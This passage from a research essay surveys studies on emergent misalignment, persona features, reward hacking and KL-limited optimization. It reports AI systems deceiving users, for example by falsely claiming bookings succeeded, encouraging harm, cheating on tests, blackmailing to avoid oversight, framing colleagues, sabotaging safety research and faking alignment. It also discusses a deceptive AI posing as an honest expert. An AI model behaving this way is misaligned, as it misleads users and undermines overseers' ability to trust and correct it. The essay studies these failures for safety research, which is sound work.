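|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.99% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 99% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 1% | 98% | 1% |
| 10 | practically zero | 99% | 1% |

More examples about cars would never favour the odd character over the saboteur, since both predict them equally well. The saboteur would keep his 100 to 1 advantage from the prior unless the training data also included good answers on other subjects.

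The table leaves out the merely incompetent adviser, who is probably far more common than the saboteur. But incompetent people get some answers right, because being wrong every time takes some knowledge of the right answer. If such an adviser has a weight of 1 in 100 and is wrong half the time, then after ten wrong answers in a row he is about ten times less likely than the saboteur.

Fine-tuning adjusts a network in small steps rather than performing this kind of calculation. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, while for code it took 75% incorrect answers. A saboteur who is always wrong couldn't have written either mixture, so if a character is responsible, it must be one who hides bad answers among good ones.

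### Looking for the character inside the network

At each token, a language model's internal activity is a list of thousands of numbers, few of which mean anything on their own. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns to rebuild each list by adding together a few directions, called features, from a very large set. Because only a few features are active at once, researchers can often guess what a feature represents from the texts that activate it most. They can then test the guess by steering, which means adding or subtracting a multiple of the feature's direction in the model's activity as it generates text.

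Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activity while it read pretraining text. They compared the model's activity on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and took the 1,000 features that had strengthened most. They steered the original model with each of these and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment without making more than 10% of replies incoherent.

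Wang and colleagues call the strongest of the ten features the toxic persona feature. In pretraining text, it activates mostly on the speech of morally questionable characters. In chats, it activates on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions, especially those that ask the model to adopt a persona. Adding this feature made the original GPT-4o reply like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. The subtraction result is more informative, because the researchers had picked the ten features for their ability to misalign the original model when added.

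Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm, including one for descriptions of what not to do. This makes sense, since people who write flagrantly bad advice are often joking. The toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more crimes without making it less accurate, whereas a satire feature did make it less accurate. No single feature produced the same pattern of bad behaviour as any fine-tuned model, so fine-tuning seems to have strengthened a group of disreputable characters rather than just one.

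In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues developed a method that doesn't require a sparse autoencoder. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method starts with a plain-language description of a trait, such as "evil", and automatically finds a matching direction in the model's activity, which they call a persona vector. Developers can use the vector to monitor or weaken the trait. They can also add it during fine-tuning to keep the model from learning the trait. The idea is that if the vector already produces the evil behavior in the training examples, the network doesn't have to change to produce it. Prompts that ask for an unwanted trait during training seem to work for a similar reason.

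Steering shows that a feature can cause misalignment, but fine-tuning might cause it in another way. A better test is to fine-tune a model while preventing the feature from strengthening. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) did this with a small, fixed set of features on six fine-tuning subjects and reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95%. This suggests that fine-tuning causes misalignment largely through features like these.

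The effect is also easy to undo. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had trained on insecure code and gave it 35 more steps of training, using fewer than 200 examples. After training on secure code, 0.1% of its replies were still misaligned, compared with 0.5% after training on correct health advice. The health advice removed most of the misalignment but was less effective than secure code at stopping the model from writing insecure code. This fits the idea that fine-tuning changes which character answers, since so little health advice would be unlikely to erase misalignment that the model had learned from scratch. However, some other bad behaviours had not returned to normal after 180 steps.

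### Tracing the features to web pages

If the features predate fine-tuning, they must come from something in the pretraining text. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried to identify that source in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They fine-tuned four openly available models on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security, and separate copies on good advice about the same subjects. After training on the harmful advice, 17% to 35% of replies were misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% after training on the good advice.

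Comparing the two copies of each model cancels out changes that any medical or legal training would cause. Most of the features that differed had no obvious connection to safety. Among the rest, training on bad advice had strengthened features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and weakened features for refusals, empathy and the assistant's identity. Vetter and colleagues picked about 30 promising features per model and used them to steer the well-behaved copies.

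| Model | Misaligned after bad advice | Features that worked | Strongest feature | Misaligned when steered with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23–27% | 4 of 33 | Propagandistic praise | 25% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 21–27% | 5 of 25 | Machiavellian strategist | 16% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17–28% | 7 of 39 | Prescriptive gender morality | 35% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25–35% | 9 of 29 | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62% |

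The 62% comes from one feature in one model, at that feature's most effective strength. The feature made Gemma 3 call itself a harmful assistant and propose cruel plans, though the model sometimes added that the plans were hypothetical. Only 25 of the 126 features caused any coherent misalignment. Still, features picked at random from the same pool had almost no effect. In Gemma 2, Llama and Qwen, their best results averaged 0.2% or less, compared with 2% to 5% for the chosen features.

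How much a feature strengthened during fine-tuning did not predict how much misalignment it caused when steered. This fits poorly with the simplest version of the persona account, in which the villain whose feature strengthens most causes most of the misalignment.

Steering also reduced misalignment, both by weakening features for villains and by strengthening features typical of the usual assistant. Strengthening a feature for claims about being an assistant cut Llama's misalignment after fine-tuning on bad medical advice from 23% to 2%. In Gemma 2, strengthening a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty cut it from 28% to 1%. The two approaches seem to be roughly equally effective.

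To trace 23 harmful features, Vetter and colleagues ran a million web documents through the models and ranked the documents by how strongly they activated each feature. The models' training data is secret, so the documents came from an open collection that is probably similar. Some features were most strongly activated by descriptions of fictional villains, often on fan sites. Others were most strongly activated by writing about domination and control, including first-person accounts of abuse and reports of vigilantes. For the sarcasm features, the top documents were mocking pages on a wide range of subjects, many of them from political blogs.

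This doesn't prove that such pages created the features. It also doesn't show how common villains are in the prior, because the sample drew equally from 24 topics, regardless of how much of the web each takes up.

Vetter and colleagues then fine-tuned models on the pages themselves. For three of the features, they selected 1,000 documents that scored highly for misalignment, had a model write a question that each document could answer, and cleaned up the formatting while keeping the original content and tone. The fine-tuned models rarely gave replies that were both misaligned and coherent. The highest rate of misalignment was 4.6%, in a version of Gemma 3 that gave incoherent replies 32% of the time. More than half of Llama's replies were incoherent at every setting.

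They then had GPT-4o mini write new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. These synthetic pairs raised Gemma 3's misalignment to 10.4%, with just under 10% of replies incoherent. Pairs based on documents that activated a Gemma 3 feature also raised Gemma 2's misalignment, to 10.8%.

Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning ties an existing persona to the assistant's role rather than teaching the model a new one. A pretrained model can already write a tyrant's speech in a novel. On this view, fine-tuning changes which character replies when a user asks for help. A villain's biography from a fan site would then teach the model little about how to reply to users, because it doesn't show the villain replying to one, whereas a synthetic answer written in the villain's spirit does.

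Fine-tuning on pairs that GPT-4o mini wrote, inspired by random web documents, still produced misalignment rates of 4.0% in Gemma 3 and 3.8% in Gemma 2. The chosen documents produced a rate of 6.3% in Gemma 2 under the same settings. Vetter and colleagues conclude that the content of the chosen documents contributed the larger share of the effect. That is true of Gemma 3, but in Gemma 2 the random documents produced 60% of the effect.

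It is also unclear whether the synthetic pairs worked because they were in question-and-answer form or because a model had phrased them. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written material that included bad answers to maths questions and insecure code from public projects. As long as the model stayed coherent, under 1% of its replies were misaligned. So question-and-answer form isn't enough if the answers are merely wrong. One possible reason is that people who answer a maths question wrongly are usually trying to get it right and write accordingly, whereas a model told to invent a wrong answer writes like someone who knows it is wrong. Nobody has yet separated these explanations by having people write deliberately harmful answers.

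### Has the model just lost its safety training?

Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning weakens the assistant's good behavior. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested this by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on harmless but unusual examples. One set expressed unpopular tastes in art, music and architecture. The other gave correct answers involving manure or medical stool samples. Of the coherent replies, 5.9% were misaligned after fine-tuning on the unpopular tastes and 4.5% after fine-tuning on the manure and stool-sample answers.

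Vetter and colleagues used the same model and judge, and got 23% to 27% with harmful advice. Their training settings differed, so the comparison is rough, but strangeness alone might account for about a fifth of the effect. Even that fifth may not come entirely from lost habits, because a writer who insists on unpopular tastes may sound like someone who enjoys provoking people.

Wang and colleagues tested this more directly with a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Training on wrong advice made this version and the ordinary one about equally misaligned, which suggests that emergent misalignment isn't only the loss of safety training, since this version had little to lose. The test was imperfect because 7% of the model's replies were already misaligned, and about half of those recommended suicide to users with everyday problems. Training on harmless human-written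 data sometimes tripled that rate, but the misaligned replies stayed in the same few areas, whereas training on wrong advice spread them widely. Fine-tuning appears to have two separate effects, worsening faults a model already has and changing its character more generally.

Fine-tuning doesn't simply return the model to its pretrained state either. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misaligned models' scores usually differed from those of the pretrained model. But there were signs that the misaligned models did badly on the same questions as the pretrained model. A model's internal activity on a test question before the narrow fine-tuning could also help predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. So the pretrained model seems to influence which questions get misaligned answers, without determining how misaligned those answers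 are.

### Has its cast of characters broken down?

Costa and Vicente think fine-tuning both moves the assistant towards a darker character and damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct, which they call persona-model collapse. The first change alone would leave the model's other characters intact. Their main evidence is that misaligned models playing 100 different people gave more extreme and less consistent answers to a moral questionnaire.

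Fine-tuning on secure code also made answers less consistent, but when repeated answers to a question differed, they mostly differed by one point on the scale of 0 to 5. After insecure code, between half and three-quarters of the varying answers differed by two points or more. For GPT-4o, answers differed by at least four points in 109 of the 3,000 combinations of person and question after insecure code, compared with two after secure code and none before fine-tuning.

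The models hadn't become generally incompetent. None of the four lost detectable accuracy on a broad knowledge test, and GPT-4o made no errors in 300 attempts to look up numbers in a table, using the same response format as the questionnaire. The extreme answers appeared again on a personality test. In two Qwen models, the differences between the people they played increased most in the fine-tuned versions that had lost the most alignment, though each trend is based on four versions.

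But a change of character could produce some of the same symptoms. A sarcastic or theatrical villain asked to play 100 ordinary people might play them all as caricatures. The table test rules out a villain who can't follow instructions, but the villain could still be following them badly on purpose. A change of character doesn't obviously explain the less varied internal states that Costa and Vicente found in Qwen3, but nobody has shown that restoring that variety would restore alignment.

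### Are the features just close together?

Minegishi and colleagues offer an explanation of emergent misalignment that doesn't involve characters. A network represents more features than it has dimensions, so some features overlap, and strengthening one also strengthens those that overlap with it. According to Vetter and colleagues' summary, Minegishi and colleagues found that fine-tuning data is more likely to cause emergent misalignment if its features lie close to toxic ones.

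Li and colleagues, whose work Costa and Vicente discuss, found that a prompt's distance from the centre of the training data, measured before fine-tuning, predicted whether the response would be harmful afterwards. Distance and harm were related differently when a model was told to play an evil persona. If fine-tuning simply switched on the same persona, we would expect the relationship to be the same in both cases.

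These findings are evidence against a single switch from good to evil, but they don't rule out a role for characters. Features may lie close together because the same people express them. If swindlers in the training text tend to flatter, boast and give bad financial advice, a network might well store those traits near each other. Overlap between features becomes a competing explanation when it joins traits that no author combines, because fine-tuning could then spread harmful behavior in ways that researchers studying characters would miss.

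### How far to trust the rates

Gupta and colleagues criticize how researchers measure emergent misalignment. Many studies use about 50 questions and some use fewer than ten, so a high rate of misaligned answers may be weak evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary conversations. The judge's instructions often include a remark that the tested model might be harmful, which could bias the scores.

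The measured misalignment rate also depends on the cutoff. Gupta and colleagues rescored the same replies from a model trained on bad legal advice and got a rate of 27% or 42%, depending only on whether an alignment score of exactly 30 counted as misaligned. Judges tend to give round numbers, so many replies score exactly 30. Averaging over the judge's likely scores gave 33% under either rule. Replacing the judge with a newer model raised the rate for the model trained on unpopular tastes from 3.7% to 8.0%.

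Vetter and colleagues accept that their method has these weaknesses, but note that in another study, the same kind of judge agreed with two human raters 91% and 93% of the time. Their central comparison, of at least 17% after bad advice with at most 0.4% after good advice, would probably hold with a different judge. The gap between chosen and random documents in Gemma 2 is much less certain.

Gupta and colleagues also tested two classifiers that other researchers had built to detect deception from a model's internal activity. On harmless material, the classifiers wrongly reported deception in at least 87% of cases where the model was being sarcastic or playing an actor who recites a lie. A feature that responds to villains' speech might similarly mark a subject or a tone rather than a character with intentions. Steering gives some protection against this mistake, because a feature that marked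 only the subject of villainy would be unlikely to make a model recommend robbing a bank, but it doesn't show that the feature represents anyone's intentions.

### When the training signal is a score

In all these experiments, the model learned by copying bad answers. An anchored optimizer receives only a score, not answers to copy, and Wang and colleagues also tested a version of this setup. They used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, on questions about code, health, law and car maintenance. One grader rewarded accurate answers and another rewarded inaccurate ones. Models rewarded for inaccuracy became more misaligned as training went on.

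O3-mini was trained with scores, which carry far less information than written answers. This training didn't show it how a villain talks, so the villain's manner had to come from the model itself. Its written reasoning sometimes contains hints of the source. The original o3-mini often reminded itself that it was ChatGPT, while models rewarded for inaccuracy sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona, or AntiGPT and DAN, characters from well-known jailbreaks. The effect was stronger in a version of o3-mini trained without safety data. There was no such difference when GPT-4o was trained to copy bad answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own replies, so it has few chances to be rewarded for a character it rarely plays.

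These runs are the closest of the experiments to prior-anchored optimization, and they show an effect that the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty leaves out. The formula treats every prompt separately, so if a reward applies only to questions about cars, the answers to all other questions stay exactly as they were in the reference. This holds for best-of-N and quantilizers, because they choose among replies from an unchanged model. Reinforcement learning changes a network that answers every question, so rewarding a saboteur character for bad advice about cars can also bring it out in conversations where it was never rewarded. A KL divergence measured only on the training prompts would not detect this. Even a KL limit that covered every prompt might not prevent it, since a couple of nats can be enough to make a rare character common.

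Wang and colleagues chose which stage of each run to report based on how coherent the model still was, not how far it had moved from the original, so their results don't show what a given KL budget would have allowed. Steering results are even harder to relate to a KL budget, because forcing a feature to an unusual strength may produce replies that the model would almost never write by itself. The 62% from Gemma 3 is therefore no guide to the character's prior weight. The graders in the reinforcement-learning runs also rewarded wrong answers directly, which gave a saboteur an advantage over an honest adviser that it wouldn't have if they rewarded good advice.

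## When does a reward favour the deceptive character?

Outside experiments that deliberately reward wrong answers, developers usually reward something they want, such as a satisfied user, a sale or a program that passes its tests. Optimizing for such a reward amplifies a deceptive character only if that character's replies score higher than honest ones. This can happen when the score depends on what people like or believe, when a system can earn the score without doing the task, or when the task demands more ability than honest authors usually show. There is fairly good evidence that ordinary rewards can make a model more dishonest, but less evidence that a deceptive character is responsible. Nobody seems to have tested whether tasks that demand unusual ability favour such a character.

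### Lies that the scorer misses

A dishonest salesman can make every true claim about a product that an honest one can, and can add false ones, so if buyers can't check, his best pitch is at least as good as the honest salesman's. Checking removes this advantage only if it is strict enough for the amount of selection.

As an invented example, suppose that 1% of a base model's sales pitches contain a lie. Suppose also that a pitch with a lie scores above every honest pitch if the scorer misses the lie, and below every honest pitch if the scorer catches it. Best-of-N then returns a pitch with an undetected lie whenever the N drafts include at least one.

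| Lies the scorer misses | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9.6% | 63% | 100% |
| 1 in 10 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

When the system returns the highest-scoring of N drafts, lies become rarer than in the base model only if the scorer misses fewer than one lie in N. With 100 drafts, a scorer that catches nine lies in ten still lets the share of lies rise from 1% to 9.5%, because the system returns the few lies that the scorer misses.

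Every practical score misses something. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that training has to compress complicated human values into something much simpler, such as a single number or a pass mark. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes lowering the score of replies that the reward model is uncertain about. This may work against strange replies, but a skilled liar's reply can look ordinary.

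### Approval from users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked for help with a booking, and the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users said they wanted to take drugs, steal or hurt someone, and gave good ratings for encouragement. The model learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training.

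Williams and colleagues then changed the second setting so that only some users rewarded encouragement. These users' descriptions implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when they made up 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while giving the others proper advice. We would expect this if training reweights characters, since a flatterer should gain weight only in conversations where flattery is rewarded. But a model could also learn a simple rule for recognizing gullible users without having a flatterer in its prior.

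Other results don't settle which of these happened. Harmful behaviour learned in one setting often appeared in others, which suggests a character with lasting traits, but scores on standard tests of flattery and toxicity hardly changed. When the model wrote private reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, which is not how a cynical manipulator would think. Williams and colleagues warn that such reasoning may not reflect what produced the reply.

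Any anchor in this experiment was weak. The training method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, normally compares the model with a reference copy, which restrains it somewhat. But Williams and colleagues ran it repeatedly, each time on conversations with the latest model, and describe no limit on the total KL divergence. The model found new behaviour only by random sampling, so the first mildly harmful replies must have come from its own distribution. Later rounds could build on these replies to reach behaviour the original model would almost never have shown.

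Williams and colleagues used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove training conversations that it judged harmful. The booking assistant then stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and began to talk users out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter had removed the obvious lies, so the subtler manipulation earned the highest ratings among the conversations that remained.

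Williams and colleagues chose the simulated users' weaknesses, so the experiment can't tell us how many real users would reward such behaviour.

### Sales, votes and engagement

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) rewarded models for winning over an audience. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. The model wrote two versions for each item, and 20 simulated people with different biographies chose between them. One training method fine-tuned the model on the winning version, and the other also trained it to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked the models' output for each kind of harm, using 1,024 new items per task.

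The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods. The table below compares each model before and after training, using only the method that included comments. The win rate is the trained model's against the original, so 50% would mean no improvement.

| Task and model | Win rate | Harm measured | Before | After |
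|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Harm rose in five of the six cases, even though the instructions told the models to stay truthful. But some of the increases were tiny. Llama made misrepresentations in about 23 pitches before training and about 27 afterwards. Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate, so falsehood can't have been the only way to win.

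El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by features such as age, education and income. Averaged over models and methods, misrepresentation in sales still rose by 18% and populist rhetoric by 19%. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by 6%. Whether the reward favours dishonesty seems to depend a good deal on who is judging. The gain in sales, at least, carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's descriptions in 56% of 925 comparisons.

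This training had no KL penalty. The choice between two versions is a mild form of selection, because best-of-2 can at most double the probability of any reply. If fine-tuning had only reproduced that choice, the rate of false posts could at most have doubled. Qwen's rate rose by a factor of 2.4 after training on the winning posts alone, and by 2.9 when the training included comments. This suggests that fine-tuning increased false posts more than the selection alone would have. The counts are small, though (about 17 false posts before training, and 41 and 49 afterwards), so chance could explain why the increases exceeded a factor of two.

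The falsehoods don't suggest a schemer. One pitch described a watch case as silicone, which the product description had not mentioned. One post gave a bombing's death toll as 80 when the article reported at least 78. A careless copywriter could have made either error. El and Zou also measured harm only within the tasks they trained on, so they have little evidence of a broader change of character.

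### Political persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tests selection more cleanly. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with language models that tried to change their minds. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. In some conditions, the system generated at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive.

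Best-of-N selection anchored the replies to the base distribution. With 12 drafts, no reply could become more than 12 times as likely at a given turn, though this limit compounds over a conversation. The model that wrote the drafts did not change, so any change in its conversation had to come from selecting replies it could already write.

On two Llama models with only general chat training, selection moved opinions by a further 2.3 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. On models that companies had trained extensively, the added shift in opinion averaged about 0.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that those models' replies vary less, which would leave less to choose from.

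Selection for persuasion therefore made the replies less accurate, but lying doesn't seem to have been what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues explicitly told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims and was, if anything, slightly less persuasive. Across all the conditions, replies with more factual claims were more persuasive, but the number of inaccurate claims made no detectable difference once the analysis accounted for the total number of claims.

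The score seems to have favoured writers who pack their arguments with facts, some of whom get the facts wrong. An honest expert who knew as many facts would probably have scored just as well. But if fact-filled political argument in the prior comes disproportionately from people careless with the truth, rewarding facts will also increase carelessness. The 2.2-point loss looks like this kind of carelessness and gives no sign of a hidden manipulator.

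### Cheating on tests

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) set up an extreme case with 103 programming problems whose tests they had altered to be wrong. A program could pass by quitting before the tests ran, or by recognizing the test inputs and returning the expected answers. The instructions hinted at both tricks. An honest solution would usually fail, so the reward strongly favoured cheating.

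Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on these problems with reinforcement learning. After 24 steps, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time. They also behaved worse on tests unrelated to programming. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a system that would detect misaligned AI. In another, a trading assistant could gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking financial rules. Misalignment rose at about the time cheating began, and it did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

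A change of character explains this result more easily than it explains the sales results. In a second set of runs, the training instructions described cheating as acceptable. The models still learned to cheat, but scored about as well on the misalignment tests as models that had never learned to. Since the habit was the same in both sets of runs, it can't explain the broader misbehaviour by itself. The difference seems to have come from what the cheating implied about the person doing it. Jose and Stastny think pretraining links cheating with other bad behaviour, which makes sense if the cheats in human writing tend to be dishonest in other ways.

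But Golechha and colleagues, whose tests Jose and Stastny adapted, found no measurable benefit from such instructions in the models they studied. Jose and Stastny used only one model and one set of problems. They also don't describe a KL budget, so their result shows that a gameable reward can bring out a broadly bad character, but not that it would do so in a model kept close to its reference.

Their design follows that of MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who also trained models on programming tasks where cheating was possible. Those models went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share their developers' aims. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models had first learned about reward hacks from text added to their training. That text probably made cheating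 more likely before any reward was given.

In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Mia Taylor and colleagues found that models also became broadly misaligned after training on demonstrations of cheating at harmless tasks. This supports the link between cheating and a bad character. But the models learned by copying examples, without a score that could favour a cheat over an honest character, so the finding is not evidence about how an anchored optimizer would behave.

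### Tasks beyond ordinary ability

In all these experiments, deception helped because the score missed something. Jermyn's argument in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* doesn't need a flawed score in the same way. Even if the score accurately measures the quality of the work, asking for better work can change who writes it. The argument has four steps:

1. A designer prompts a base model to describe how a good person would do a task, and takes one sample. The result is about as useful as a random good person. It is very unlikely to help an AI take over the world, and just as unlikely to solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry.
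2. The designer adds to the prompt that the person is extremely capable. This can produce work at the top of the human range, along with the risks that able people already pose. A well-meaning biologist might invent something that also makes it easier to engineer a pandemic.
3. To go further, the designer draws many samples and keeps the best. The best work may now come from authors who are rare in the base distribution, including biologists more capable than any who are likely to be alive.
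4. Some of these rare authors may not be human. One could be a deceptive AI that poses as a brilliant and good biologist.

The first three steps are convincing. The fourth requires the deceptive AI to do better work than nearly all the honest authors, since extra draws alone wouldn't raise its share of the output. Suppose that the quality of honest authors' work follows a bell curve. The deceptive AI has a prior weight of 1 in 10,000, and its work follows a curve of the same width, centred three standard deviations higher. (These figures are also invented.)

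| Fraction that the quantilizer keeps | Deceptive AI's share |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.01% |
| Top 10% | 0.1% |
| Top 1% | 0.7% |
| Top 0.1% | 5% |
| Top 0.01% | 22% |
| Top 0.001% | 66% |

If the prior also contained an honest AI with the same ability and nine times the deceptive AI's weight, the deceptive AI's share could never exceed a tenth. So the argument depends on what proportion of the most capable authors in the prior are deceptive. Human writing contains no real examples of minds far beyond human ability, so a model asked to write as one has to extrapolate or draw on fiction, where such minds are often hostile. This makes Jermyn's worry plausible, but no one has measured the proportion.

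Some evidence suggests that drawing more samples reaches much rarer behaviour. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a test with 313 harmful requests, such as one for help writing an email to trick people out of their bank details. None used a trick to get around the model's safety training. Drawing 10,000 replies to each request multiplied the number of requests with at least one harmful reply by 6 to 60. However, these requests openly asked for harm, and nothing in the test selected the harmful replies. The test supports the third step but does not address the fourth.

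Jermyn doubts that quantilizing is worth its compute because the benefit grows slowly with the number of samples. Keeping the best of 1,000 samples provides about 10 bits of selection, and keeping the best of a million provides only about 20. One commenter replied that developers might avoid drawing so many samples for every answer by training a second model on the selected outputs.

The same commenter thought Jermyn had misjudged the purpose of quantilizers. The commenter saw them as a way to be safer than systems with no base distribution when the training distribution is safe and mild filtering is enough. The example above supports the commenter's view that an unsafe training distribution matters more than the filtering. Making selection a hundred times harsher, by keeping the top 0.01% instead of the top 1%, raises the deceptive AI's share from 0.7% to 22%. Making the deceptive AI a hundred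 times more common in the prior, while still keeping the top 1%, raises its share to about 63%.

Another commenter proposed feeding a model's outputs back into its training, so that the work it produces when imitating a fairly good biologist gradually improves. The designer would never have to request an author far outside the model's usual range, which might keep the model from suddenly switching from imitating humans to imitating an AI. Jermyn thought this somewhat better than asking directly for superhuman work, but could easily imagine a gradual path from an average human to a very dangerous model.

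### Rewards that make harmful characters rarer

When the scorer ranks harmful replies last, best-of-N returns a harmful reply only if all N drafts are harmful. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* points this out in a proof. In the letter about an inheritance, the swindler's weight was 67%. Best-of-5 would cut his share to about 13%, and best-of-20 to about 1 in 3,000.

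Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether reinforcement learning can have a similar effect across many subjects. They replaced 5% of a model's usual training with conversations that rewarded fifteen traits, such as honesty, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. A comparison model received the same amount of training without the replacement. The model rewarded for good traits did better on 44 of 53 tests of safety and beneficial behaviour, and significantly worse on three. Its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher.

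To separate the effect of the reward from that of the conversations, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded only general helpfulness and following instructions. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, whereas the model rewarded for good traits improved significantly on seven. So the improvement came from rewarding good traits, not from the conversations alone.

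The effects also spread beyond the training subjects. When all the replacement conversations were about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health. On a coding test with impossible problems, its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.14 to 0.40. Habits of good medical advice would not obviously stop a model from cheating at programming, so a general shift in the assistant's character seems more likely. Part of the improvement across the wider set of tests came from caution, since the model trained on all the subjects refused 24% of requests and the comparison model refused 13%. But when both models answered, the model trained on all the subjects still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

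The two models had the same starting point and amount of training, but Jagadeesh and colleagues did not match them for KL divergence, so the better one may just have moved further from the original. This kind of reward also works only on dishonesty the grader can recognize.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to bring out a harmful character by instructing both models to give misleading medical advice. The comparison model's average score on five health tests fell from 0.40 to 0.14, while the score of the model rewarded for good traits fell only from 0.46 to 0.34. Instructions to be a careful medical adviser improved both models about equally. If rewarding good traits made their opposites easier to elicit, as in Nardo's definition of the Waluigi effect, the model rewarded for good traits should have been easier to corrupt.

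## Does a limit on KL divergence keep harmful characters rare?

Rewarding good traits can make harmful characters rarer, but developers can't always recognize or score the traits they want. To protect against a flawed reward, they limit KL divergence, which keeps the model close to an anchor they trust. In theory this protection can fail badly, because the anchor only imitates the people developers trust, and an optimizer can exploit the difference. In practice, KL penalties have greatly reduced emergent misalignment in small models. But those models were anchored to assistants that already behaved well, and the penalties also made the models learn less.

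### The imitator and the person

Suppose a bank wants an AI adviser that behaves like its best human adviser. It trains an imitator on some of her conversations, then optimizes the imitator for sales under a KL limit. She never asks customers for their passwords, but the training conversations aren't enough to rule this out, so the imitator gives such a request a probability of, say, 1 in 1,000. If asking for the password leads to more sales, the optimized imitator may ask every time.

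| Behaviour drawn from | Compared with | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser | The imitator | 0.001 nats |
| The optimizer | The imitator | 6.9 nats |
| The optimizer | The adviser | Infinite |

Training the imitator reduces the first of these divergences, and the KL limit controls the second. The bank cares about the third, which can be large even when the first two are small. This is possible because KL divergence doesn't follow the rule for ordinary distances, under which two towns that are each within a mile of a third must be within two miles of each other.

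Cohen and colleagues prove this with a simpler case. A trusted person never takes a certain action, an imitator takes it with some small probability, and the optimizer copies the imitator. The optimizer's divergence from the imitator is then zero and the person's divergence from the imitator is very small, but the optimizer's divergence from the person is infinite.

A system that asks for a password in only 1 in 1,000 conversations has an infinite KL divergence from an adviser who never asks. The danger is that an optimizer can raise that rate a lot with only a small KL divergence from the original system. In the bank's case, 6.9 nats is enough to raise it from 1 in 1,000 conversations to every conversation.

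Limiting total variation distance instead can be worse. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to any set of outcomes. Under a limit of 0.1, an optimizer could move 10% of the probability from ordinary actions to the highest-scoring one, even if the anchor were a perfect copy of the adviser and she would never take that action. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only actions that are optimal for the score become more likely. A finite KL limit would at least rule out anything with zero probability under the anchor, but a learned anchor rarely assigns zero probability to anything.

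### Why new situations weaken the limit

Cohen and colleagues work out how much probability an imitator must give to things that the person would never do. Their imitator is idealized and predicts by Solomonoff induction, which considers every computer program that could have produced the behaviour seen so far. Each program starts with a weight that halves for every extra bit of length, so the imitator favours simple explanations. It then updates the weights by Bayes' rule. The programs have the same role as the characters in the mixture formula.

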